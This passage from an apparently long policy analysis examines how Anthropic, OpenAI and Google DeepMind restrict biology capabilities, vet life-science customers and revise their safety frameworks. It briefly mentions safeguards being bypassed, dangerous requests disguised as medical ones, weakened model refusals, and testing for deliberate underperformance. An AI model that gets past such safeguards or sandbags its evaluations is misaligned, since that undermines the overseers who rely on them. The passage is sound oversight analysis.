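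The arrangement protects trade secrets, and a company's own staff may be better than outsiders at recognising an experiment that doesn't belong to any of its projects. But it also means that the first people to judge possible misuse work for an organisation that could be embarrassed by what they find. A well-run drug company would probably catch a dishonest employee. Misuse would be harder to catch at a small laboratory where the only person able to review the records is also the person misusing the model, so Anthropic's vetting would have to exclude such a laboratory at the start.

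### The position with version 5.2

Fable 5.2 still hands over a large fraction of dual-use biology requests, and Anthropic still does not recommend it for professional biology or drug development. Life scientists who pass the verification programme's checks can use Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $40 per million of output. In September, Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. Vetted scientists therefore pay less for Mythos 5.2 than the public paid for its predecessor a few months earlier, so Anthropic doesn't seem to be using the biology restrictions to create an expensive product for drug companies. It could still profit from the access, because a laboratory that runs long automated projects may use a very large number of tokens.

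Other models are becoming better at the work that Fable blocks. In one of Anthropic's tests, models design proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is often the first step in making a drug. Claude Opus 5.5, from the company's less powerful range, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. That was higher than the 79.1% scored by Mythos 5.1, the restricted model that Anthropic released in September, but lower than the 85.1% scored by Mythos 5.2.

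This makes it harder to protect the public by restricting only the most powerful model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic released the earlier Opus 5 without the biology fallback it used on Fable, because it considered Opus 5 less dangerous in biology. If each new Opus model roughly matches the previous Mythos, Anthropic will repeatedly have to choose between extending the restrictions to cheaper models and accepting that the public can do what only vetted scientists could before.

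### Who had fuller access in the meantime

Anthropic's own researchers had fuller access than the public. They gave Mythos 5.1 protein-design software and sent its designs to two outside organisations for testing. Nearly half the designs attached to their targets, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical. For three targets, the best designs attached ten times as strongly as the best entries in earlier public competitions. One of those targets was a protein from the Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. Designing a molecule that attaches to this protein is a step towards a treatment, but Fable passes requests for this kind of molecular design to a weaker model.

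The researchers also had a model that Anthropic had not released at all. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how an internal research model rewrote the code of more than 30 biology programs in under four weeks and made them run about four times as fast on average. Anthropic gave the improved code away, so other scientists benefited too.

Anthropic also made exceptions for some outsiders. Besides the first members of the verification programme, researchers who won rare disease grants could be eligible for exemptions if the biology classifiers interfered with their work, according to Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*. It is less clear which model Anthropic's drug industry partners used. The projects Anthropic described in October included the design of antibodies and of genetic instructions for cancer therapies, which the public version of Fable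 would probably have refused, so those partners must have had either a weaker model or one with fewer restrictions.

Letting a company's own scientists use a model before the public does makes sense for safety, because the company knows who they are, can monitor their work and has to study the model's abilities. But early access also gives Anthropic an advantage over other drug developers while the restrictions last. The September announcement presents the protein designs as research and doesn't mention Anthropic's own drug programmes, so it gives no sign that the company used this advantage commercially. The scores for Opus 5.5 suggest that the advantage over a vetted customer with the best Opus model would be small, at least on protein design.

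### What the block cost Anthropic, and what it gained

The block came at an awkward time for Anthropic's biology business, because the company launched Claude Science in the same month as Fable 5. HLTH reported that Claude Science ran on existing models such as Opus 4.8. Customers could therefore use it without special permission, but they did not get Anthropic's best model for biology. Anthropic would not have chosen this arrangement if it had put drug makers first.

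Anthropic's lost revenue is hard to estimate, because customers whose requests went to Opus were still paying for an Anthropic model, and the difference between the models was not always large. When Anthropic ran a general test of scientific research, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, so a biologist may have lost little on some tasks.

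The difference soon grew. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the same test in September, and Fable 5.2 later scored 74.6%, but blocked biology questions still went to Opus 5. These scores are only a rough guide to the loss in biology, because the safeguards interfere with few of the test's tasks. Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions, scored 0.7 points more than Fable 5.2. Anthropic deserves credit for keeping the block as the model became more valuable to the people who couldn't use it.

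Blocking biology let Anthropic launch Fable sooner. The company wrote that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If Fable added only 5% to that, a figure chosen for illustration, a four-week delay would have cost about $260 million. That is almost three times what the nine large drug companies among its customers would pay in a year at an assumed $10 million each. On these numbers, a company interested only in profit would block biology rather than delay the launch.

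But Anthropic would have made even more money by launching on time with only the narrow ASL-3 classifiers, at least until something went wrong. Commercial motives therefore explain well why it chose a block over a delay, but they don't explain well why it chose a broad block over a narrow one. Its concern about misuse explains that much better. Fear of another government intervention might help explain why the company kept the block, but not why it introduced it, because the export controls came after the launch.

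The order in which Anthropic reopened biology also fits the safety explanation fairly well. It began with patients, students and doctors, whose questions are the least dangerous, and did not open drug design to the public. It gave drug researchers access through vetting, which is slower to set up and limits how many customers Anthropic can serve. However, the first vetted scientists had access within 12 weeks of the launch, and Anthropic says it is investing significantly in this route, which drug companies would also have pressed for. Anthropic gives medical progress as its reason, but a company that wanted only revenue could have followed the same plan.

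### The argument that the block was unfounded

Critics had a strong case that the block was too broad. Almost nobody who asks an AI about a rash or a biology exam is making a weapon, and Anthropic accepts that many of the requests it blocked in June were almost certainly harmless. It defends the block as a temporary restriction it accepted in order to release the model early, and the August update suggests that it did intend the block to be temporary. It could probably have avoided much of the anger by stating the limits more prominently when it advertised the model to scientists.

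It is harder to decide whether the block on professional research is justified. The case against it is that Anthropic itself found the model below CB-2, and that the eight-week laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners. But Anthropic is concerned about trained teams using Fable, a much better model.

Anthropic says Fable can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could give an attacker abilities they "could not find anywhere else". It also cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies say several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. That shows that dangerous teams exist, but not that Fable would make an important difference to them. The evidence that it would comes mostly from Anthropic's own tests, which outsiders can't fully check without details that might help an attacker.

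The critics' best reply is that, if Mythos designs proteins as well as Anthropic reports, every month in which most laboratories can't use it delays some treatments for patients. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many treatments are affected. The delay is probably modest for now, since designing a molecule is only an early part of developing a drug and Opus can do some of the same work, but it will grow if the gap between the two models widens.

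### The argument that reopening was dangerous

People who worry about the reopening are concerned about the few users who would do harm, and about how little the public knows about whether the new classifier would stop them. The Next Web called the August update "a careful bet". Amazon had already found in June that someone could get past Fable's safeguards in another field, and a narrower biology block lets an attacker disguise a dangerous request as one of a wider range of permitted ones.

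Anthropic replies that the update opened everyday biology and clinical work but kept dual-use research blocked. This is a fairly good answer for the public model, because the information in a medical textbook doesn't help anyone much in making a new weapon, and Anthropic's older classifiers still screen for the most dangerous requests. The answer would be better if it included a false-negative rate, particularly one from outside testers who had tried to disguise research questions as medical ones.

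The verification programme raises a more serious version of the same worry, because it deliberately gives people the abilities that Anthropic considers most dangerous. The MCNAIR reviewers thought the tests of Mythos 5.1 were too shallow to clear stronger models, and Anthropic now invites scientists to apply for the stronger Mythos 5.2. Anthropic defends this by saying that it knows who these people are and monitors what they do. That should work against strangers and amateurs, but it offers less protection against a trusted scientist who decides to do harm. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax attacks to such a scientist, a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory.

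## OpenAI's High rating for biology and the GPT-Rosalind models

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out six days before Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It describes a model for life scientists that OpenAI trained not to refuse advanced biology questions. OpenAI rates the model High in biology, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before release. OpenAI still improved the model's biology and sold it, but the rating limited sales to organisations that OpenAI had approved. The company therefore decides which customers are safe and earns money from the ones it accepts.

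### High and Critical in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of danger for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from Low to Critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only High and Critical, and no longer sets levels for radiological or nuclear weapons.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | The model lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or helps anyone with basic training create a weapon | The model helps people with basic technical backgrounds create a known threat |
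| Critical | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or completes the whole process without people | Same, but without the part about helping anyone at all |
| Condition for release | A score of Medium or lower with safeguards in place | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

OpenAI made the High threshold stricter in one respect by now comparing a model's help with the tools people had in 2021, before ChatGPT. Anthropic adopted a similar fixed baseline in 2026.

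Other changes made the wording less strict. Under the 2023 text, a model that could guide a complete beginner through making a known weapon would be rated Critical, and OpenAI could not develop it further unless safeguards lowered its score. Under the 2025 text, the same model would be rated High, so OpenAI could keep developing it and sell it with suitable safeguards.

The High level also no longer covers a model that helps an expert develop a new threat. The Critical level does so only if the threat is highly dangerous. OpenAI's example is the most serious class of biological agents, such as smallpox. A model that helps an expert develop a new but less destructive weapon therefore falls between the two levels. This gap probably didn't affect the rating of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, because a model that good at biology would help beginners too. But it does affect the safeguards, which at High have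 to deal with attackers using known weapons, even though GPT-Rosalind's customers are experts.

The new condition for release mattered most for OpenAI's biology business. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would test a model with and without safeguards, and could release it only if the safeguarded version scored Medium or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing models rated High. OpenAI calls its old method of repeating the tests "flawed". That criticism is reasonable, because checking customers' identities can make a model safer without changing its score. But a model trained to answer advanced biology questions would probably not have met the old condition.

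OpenAI now accepts three kinds of argument that a model is safe from misuse. The company can show that people can't get dangerous help from the model even by trying to trick it, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. One argument can be enough for a given danger. The safety case for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 relies mainly on the argument about who has access.

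*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, criticises the High threshold as vague. The threshold doesn't specify whether a model counts if it enables 0.01% of novices to create a weapon, or only if it enables all of them. The post also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI needs that its safeguards work.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

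The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the reduction publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

These conditions limit OpenAI, but they limit it less the more reckless its competitor is. If a competitor released a dangerous model with no safeguards, even very modest safeguards would make OpenAI's model better protected. OpenAI could also argue that its own model added little risk, because attackers could already use the competitor's.

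A rival's behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions without an announcement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not invoke the rival clause in the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card, but the clause means that its safety rules allowed for competition ten months before Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

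### Later revisions

OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026 because of cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web. One of OpenAI's coming models, Astra, was close to the Critical threshold in that field. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still had separate tests for High and Critical biological capabilities.

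Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI's preparedness team ran the tests and reported the results to the Safety Advisory Group. Who does the testing now is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The advisory group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also chooses the group's members, who serve one-year terms. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can go ahead without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

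### The June 2025 warning and ChatGPT agent

In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach its High rating for biology. It wrote that waiting for a biological attack before deciding how much safety was enough would not be acceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that such models might help even people with no scientific background, a broader group than the novices in OpenAI's threshold.

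OpenAI had already added early versions of its safeguards to models below the threshold, such as o3. Filters screened for suspicious biology and blocked answers that looked unsafe, and human reviewers examined some cases. OpenAI could suspend users and, in the worst cases, tell the police. It tested the safeguards by pairing biologists with people skilled at bypassing AI safeguards, since few people have both kinds of expertise.

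ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. The agent could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4 two months earlier. By June 2026, OpenAI was more definite, and wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5's test results "met our threshold for High capability".

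OpenAI planned exceptions from the beginning. In the June 2025 announcement, it said it was writing rules to give vetted institutions "maximally helpful models" for biology. In a footnote, it said the safeguards on a High model would have to "bar users from gaining expert capabilities". These statements are compatible only if "users" in the footnote means the general public.

The early promise makes it less likely that OpenAI created trusted access because drug companies had complained about the safeguards. OpenAI may still have had a commercial motive, since a company that expects to restrict a product can also foresee who will pay for an exemption.

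### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the model helps scientists read the literature, form hypotheses, plan experiments and analyse the results. At first only approved business customers in the United States could use it. OpenAI also released a free plugin, available without approval, that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 biology databases and tools.

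GPT-Rosalind did better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general model, on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of laboratory research. Its biggest improvement was in designing the DNA and enzymes needed to clone genes.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Rosalind with Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to design gene therapies. The model had to predict what unpublished RNA sequences would do and design new ones. Compared with 57 earlier scores from human experts, its best result out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile at prediction and around the 84th at design. OpenAI presented this as evidence that the model was useful. Two months later, Anthropic included RNA modelling and design among its tests of whether Fable 5 could help someone make a novel weapon.

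### Where usefulness and danger overlap

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by further training GPT-5.5, its main general model at the time, on life sciences data. It then ran one set of tests to measure usefulness and another to measure risk. Scores in both sets are percentages, and higher scores mean greater ability.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
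| **Usefulness** | | | |
| Medicinal chemistry | Help turn molecules into drugs | 27.5 | 25.1 |
| Genomics | Analyse genetic data in many steps | 21.6 | 20.4 |
| LifeSciBench | Do realistic tasks set by working scientists | 63.4 | 58.8 |
| Labwork Bench | Link changes in laboratory procedures to results | 63.2 | 55.8 |
| **Risk** | | | |
| ProtocolQA | Fix errors in published procedures | 36.4 | 37.3 |
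| TroubleshootingBench | Fix errors in unpublished procedures | 53.3 | 44.1 |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer questions relevant to making a weapon | 81.1 | 78.3 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Explain failed virus experiments | 51.2 | 53.7 |
| Protein binding | Pick out the protein design that works | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| DNA design | Design better sequences than a free program | 13.6 | 13.8 |

Labwork Bench and TroubleshootingBench overlap most clearly. In Labwork Bench, the model has to work out how a change to a real laboratory procedure affects the result, for example to find out why an experiment failed. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used, added realistic mistakes and described the failed result, and the model has to find the fix. OpenAI treats success on Labwork Bench as a sign of usefulness and success on TroubleshootingBench as a sign of risk,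 although a scientist would probably say both test much the same skill.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 made its largest gain in usefulness on Labwork Bench, at 7.4 percentage points, and its largest gain in risk on TroubleshootingBench, at 9.2 points, or about 14 of the test's 156 questions. It also scored higher on TroubleshootingBench than GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer a question. OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench to measure the practical knowledge that beginners lack, and in June 2025 it had said that help with failed laboratory experiments could be "risky in the wrong hands". Such help is also some of the most valuable that OpenAI can sell to a laboratory.

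The virology results support OpenAI's claim that it can choose which abilities to improve. The company did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or on making biological threats, and the model did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on the virology test. OpenAI wrote that this was the only risk test on which the new model did worse, but its tables also show slightly lower scores on ProtocolQA and DNA design. Those differences are too small to matter, and the one on ProtocolQA is about one question out of 108.

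The protein and DNA tests are the closest to the Critical threshold, because they cover design work an expert might want help with. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored far below OpenAI's levels for concern, which were 50% for proteins and 80% for DNA. But its protein score of 3.1% may be less reassuring than it looks. The model gets five designs, only one of which attaches to its target, and OpenAI doesn't tell it how many do. Someone who knew there was only one could guess at random and be right at least once in four attempts about 59% of the time, which is above the level for concern. If the model had to name that one design and no others, its low score may largely reflect not knowing how many to choose.

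OpenAI has since replaced both tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, lists four others among its risk tests. One is about packaging genetic material in AAV, the harmless virus used in gene therapy, and another is about the function of SHP2, a protein that drug companies have tried to block to treat cancer. TroubleshootingBench is still a risk test, but OpenAI no longer lists Labwork Bench among the tests of usefulness.

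OpenAI's general models raise the same difficulty. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test in which the model predicts which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI includes the test in its assessment of biological capabilities. The stated purpose is to find out whether a model could help researchers decide what to test. A drug company would pay a lot for a model that did this well.

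### How OpenAI vets customers

Organisations must apply to use GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI checks whether an applicant does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, has a credible use for the model, oversees its own work properly and can prevent unapproved people from using the model. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance checks, which should stop most fake companies. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that buying a subscription does not give access.

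Approved customers must limit access to staff who need the model, remove access for those who no longer do, and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI monitors how customers use the model and can restrict or withdraw their access. For example, it may investigate a customer whose requests no longer match the research in their application.

OpenAI's main models have automated monitors that block dangerous answers as the model produces them, but OpenAI left this important safeguard out of GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It still uses classifiers to detect signs of misuse, but if they flag something after the customer has read the answer, OpenAI can only limit further damage. How OpenAI reviews a case depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information OpenAI can see.

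OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. This restriction is much narrower than the one for public users, and the system card doesn't give a success rate for these refusals.

Outside testers have shown that such refusals can fail without the developer noticing. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks from AI, describes tests of a later general model. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests in one test of dangerous tasks, although earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI corrected this before release, and versions with the full safeguards blocked every request throughout. SecureBio noted that companies may switch classifiers off for trusted customers, leaving only the model's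 own refusals to prevent harmful answers. This was largely the case for customers of GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

### Rosalind Biodefense

On 29 May 2026, OpenAI started Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for people working on protection against pandemics and biological attacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains that the company sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for developers it trusts. OpenAI also opened the model to selected public health and biodefence agencies of the US government and its allies.

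One of the first developers, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that check orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers don't unknowingly make something dangerous. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how the model could help design treatments for new biological threats. OpenAI is also giving access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which aims to develop vaccines within 100 days of an outbreak.

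These projects are OpenAI's best argument against simply blocking advanced biology. A company that screens DNA orders has to recognise dangerous sequences, so a model that refuses to discuss them is of little use to it. In a later paper on biodefence, OpenAI argues that advanced AI has to strengthen society's protection faster than it increases the danger.

OpenAI sponsors the developers' access, so the programme probably isn't a direct attempt to earn money from them. It could still help the business indirectly by improving OpenAI's relations with governments and making its biology models easier to defend in public. The programme is also separate from OpenAI's sales to drug companies, so even if OpenAI has good reason to give Fourth Eon the model, its checks on paying customers may not be strict enough.

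### What the High rating changed

Before launching GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI dropped its 2023 rule against releasing models that still scored High with safeguards in place. It now had to show only that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI concluded that vetting was the main safeguard GPT-Rosalind-5.5 needed, and its Safety Advisory Group approved the plan.

The rating did restrict sales, because without it OpenAI could have sold the model to anyone willing to pay. Instead, it began with approved American businesses and opened the product to organisations in other countries only on 11 September, nearly five months after the first model's launch. OpenAI must have lost some sales this way, though it hasn't estimated how many. It may also have needed the time to build up its sales and support.

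A model rated High can keep improving without a change in its rating until it reaches Critical. GPT-5.5 was already High, so the rating stayed the same when GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored nine points higher on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI's framework requires the advisory group to consider a model's level of ability when it judges the safeguards, but doesn't require any particular safeguard to become stricter as the score rises. OpenAI could therefore make the product much more useful to laboratories, and more dangerous if misused, without automatically triggering any new obligation.

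Even a Critical rating may not prevent a release. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating, and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI has not rated any GPT-Rosalind model Critical in biology, but its handling of Astra suggests that it would respond to such a rating by adding safeguards rather than giving up the product.

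Revenue could therefore more easily affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient for GPT-Rosalind, and which customers it approves, than where it sets the High threshold or whether it decides the model meets it. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was High and published a large gain on one of its own risk tests.

### The case for selling to verified organisations

OpenAI's case is that restricting the model to scientists at drug companies keeps it away from most of the attackers its High threshold describes. The threshold is about beginners, and a beginner planning an attack is unlikely to have a registered company, a research programme and a security department. Scientists at drug companies already have much of the practical knowledge that OpenAI doesn't want beginners to get, and their employers have their own reasons to notice strange behaviour.

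It also gives OpenAI more control than it would have over anonymous users, because OpenAI knows which organisation sent a request, has a contract with it and can cut it off. The AI Lab Watch post considers misuse in biology a relatively low risk for models that the developer can withdraw, because someone would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything worse happened. This argument is more convincing for fraud than for pandemics, because the first successful biological attack could already be a large one.

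The alternative, giving every scientist the more restricted public model, would slow research on treatments in order to stop a very small number of people, and vetting would probably exclude most of them anyway. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when it set up its own verification programme for life scientists.

### The seller as gatekeeper

The main objection is that OpenAI vets the customers and also earns money from those it approves. It loses a sale if it turns down a suitable applicant but still gets paid if it approves an unsuitable one, and it may never find out about that mistake.

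OpenAI's framework makes the two roles hard to separate. It lists "trusted customer relationships" as one way to establish that users are trustworthy, but a company that has paid its bills and followed the rules for years is also a customer the sales staff would not want to lose. The framework also gives little guidance on how to test whether vetting works. It suggests testing a model's refusals through attacks by experts and rewards for people who find weaknesses, but for vetting it suggests only extending access gradually and watching for abuse.

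OpenAI could test its vetting more directly, for example by paying outsiders to apply under false identities, as banks and shops do to check their controls. It could also separate the staff who approve applications from those who sell the product, and publish the number of applicants it rejects. OpenAI mentions none of these measures in its launch announcement or system card. It may have adopted some without saying so, but the public can rely only on customers' promises and OpenAI's assurances.

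The conflict of interest is probably weakest for the customers who bring in the most money. OpenAI doesn't need a financial motive to recognise Amgen and Moderna as real drug companies. The hard cases are small startups, new laboratories and organisations in countries where OpenAI can't easily check the records. Each brings in little revenue, so OpenAI would lose little by rejecting any one of them.

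But together, the laboratories that apply could become a large market, and checking them properly is slow and expensive. The commercial pressure is therefore more likely to be a general wish to process applications quickly than a temptation to approve one suspicious laboratory. That pressure probably grew in September, when OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind worldwide and announced that published prices would take effect in October.

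Withdrawing access could be harder than refusing it at the start. By the time OpenAI becomes suspicious of a customer, the customer may have built months of research around the model, and the requests that raised concern may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI has also considered pricing that would give it a share of the value of customers' discoveries. If it adopts that pricing, cutting off a laboratory could mean giving up a share of a drug's value.

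## Google DeepMind's biological threshold and its sister drug company, Isomorphic Labs

Google DeepMind's closest tie to the drug business is Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis founded inside Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021. Isomorphic designs drugs with its own specialised biology models, so it probably has little to gain from a looser threshold for Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The threshold also seems to apply only to general-purpose models. The clearest sign of commercial influence involves a specialised model, AlphaFold 3, and in that case Isomorphic's interests favoured restricting access.

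### The threshold and its wording

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so adds "expected harm at severe scale". Earlier versions described the danger differently.

| Version | What a model must do to reach the level |
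| --- | --- |
| 1.0, May 2024 | One level for significantly helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and another for significantly helping an expert develop a new one |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Significantly help someone with few resources to carry out dual-use scientific procedures, making them much more able to cause mass casualties |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Give people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
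| 3.1, April 2026 | Same, with a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm |

The first version of the threshold covered only biology and had a separate level for experts. Google dropped that level in 2025, when it extended the threshold to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current wording may still cover some experts, since a small team of trained biologists could count as medium-resourced. But the threshold no longer has a specific test for whether a model can help an expert make something new, which is the most direct concern with a specialised biology model.

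Google DeepMind (2025) said the changes in version 3.0 sharpened its definitions to pick out the most critical threats. But the new wording is harder for outsiders to apply than the old phrase about mass casualties, because Google doesn't describe the reference scenarios in the framework or put a number on "severe".

Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, a fixed baseline like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But when it then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. A competitor's weaker safeguards can therefore make a Google release easier to justify, as with OpenAI's clause about rivals.

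### Early warnings and the Gemini results

Google runs early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to the critical level. It bases these tests on the ways it thinks someone could use the model to do harm. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google examines the model more closely and draws up a response plan, because the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

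The plan usually involves stronger safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. That makes sense when a test has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. But it also means Google can respond to a model reaching the threshold by moving the threshold, and Google doesn't promise in the framework to tell the public when it does this.

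A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must approve the safety case before Google can release the model generally. Google also recommends security that can resist insiders and well-resourced criminals, but it may accept weaker security if, for example, it thinks the benefits of publishing the model's weights outweigh the risks.

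In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini made for long reasoning, crossed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That November, the company looked for scenarios in which Gemini 3 Pro could plausibly give attackers meaningful help, and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses Argon separately against the critical and tracked levels. It also covers external tests and the possibility that the model recognised it was being tested and deliberately performed badly. Google also tested how well Argon's safeguards held up against people seeking help with chemical and biological harm. Those tests don't by themselves mean that Argon reached the critical level, because Google may add safeguards before a model reaches that level.

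Google now introduces new models frequently. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model as Google's strongest. Google must fully assess a new frontier model before its first general release, but it must repeat the full assessment for a new version of an existing model only if it believes the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. Google therefore has some discretion over how often it repeats the full biological tests.

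Google also doesn't say who makes these decisions. It refers only to "the appropriate governance function" and doesn't name its members or say whether they also have commercial responsibilities. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone with an interest in Isomorphic takes part. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has the final say, subject to the board.

### Isomorphic's money and leadership

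Hassabis ran both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic until August 2026. He then became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and said he would spend more time at Isomorphic (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day management of Google DeepMind and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The person in charge of Gemini's development no longer also runs a drug company, but Hassabis still has a senior role at both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic.

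Isomorphic has raised far more money than Anthropic is known to have spent on its drug programmes. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) lists rounds of $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, or $7.7 billion in total. Announcing the latest round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) said that Alphabet had again made a significant investment, but it did not disclose the size of Alphabet's stake. Other investors included Sequoia Capital, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund.

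Drug companies also pay Isomorphic for research. In January 2024 it announced agreements with Eli Lilly, which paid $45 million on signing, and Novartis, which paid $37.5 million. Lilly could pay up to $1.7 billion more and Novartis up to $1.2 billion more if the projects reach agreed milestones, plus royalties. The signing payments were less than 3% of the possible total before royalties, so almost all the value depends on finding molecules that work. This gives Isomorphic a stake in its partners' discoveries, an arrangement OpenAI has only considered.

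Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another partnership on 19 November, with MSD, the drug company called Merck in the US. According to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026), Isomorphic will design small molecules, the chemical compounds in most pills, to treat a type of cancer. MSD will provide its own data, and will develop and sell any resulting drug. This deal also includes an upfront payment from MSD and further payments if the work succeeds.

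None of Isomorphic's drugs had reached human trials by mid-November 2026. The company reported positive laboratory results in cancer and immune disease, in its own programmes and those with partners. It had aimed to start trials by the end of 2025, and its more recent target, according to AiSeek, was the end of 2026. Investors have put billions of dollars into a company whose drugs have not yet been shown to help patients.

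This gives Alphabet a large interest in biology, but a different one from Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Those companies sell general models to biologists, and false positives annoy their customers. Isomorphic sells drug research and hopes to sell drugs. Its advantage over competitors comes from better models, and it would lose that advantage if everyone could use them. If anything, its interests favour keeping the best biology models private.

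Google also has the more familiar incentive to avoid heavy restrictions on Gemini, because it sells Gemini to businesses, including drug companies. It would have this incentive even if Isomorphic didn't exist.

### Which models the framework covers

Google's framework defines frontier models as those that "display significant generality", perform a wide range of tasks, and have general abilities close to or beyond those of Google's other models. Gemini clearly fits this definition. AlphaFold 3 takes a list of molecules and predicts the shape they form together. AlphaGenome, another Google DeepMind model, predicts how changes in DNA affect the activity of genes. Neither can hold a conversation, write software or plan an experiment, so on an ordinary reading both fall outside the definition, however much they can do in biology.

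Google doesn't name AlphaFold, AlphaGenome or any other specialised biology model in version 3.1. It says it may check models "not on the frontier" to see whether they need a full assessment. That check could cover a specialised model, but its criteria include size and performance on general tests, which wouldn't reveal much about a program that only predicts molecular structures.

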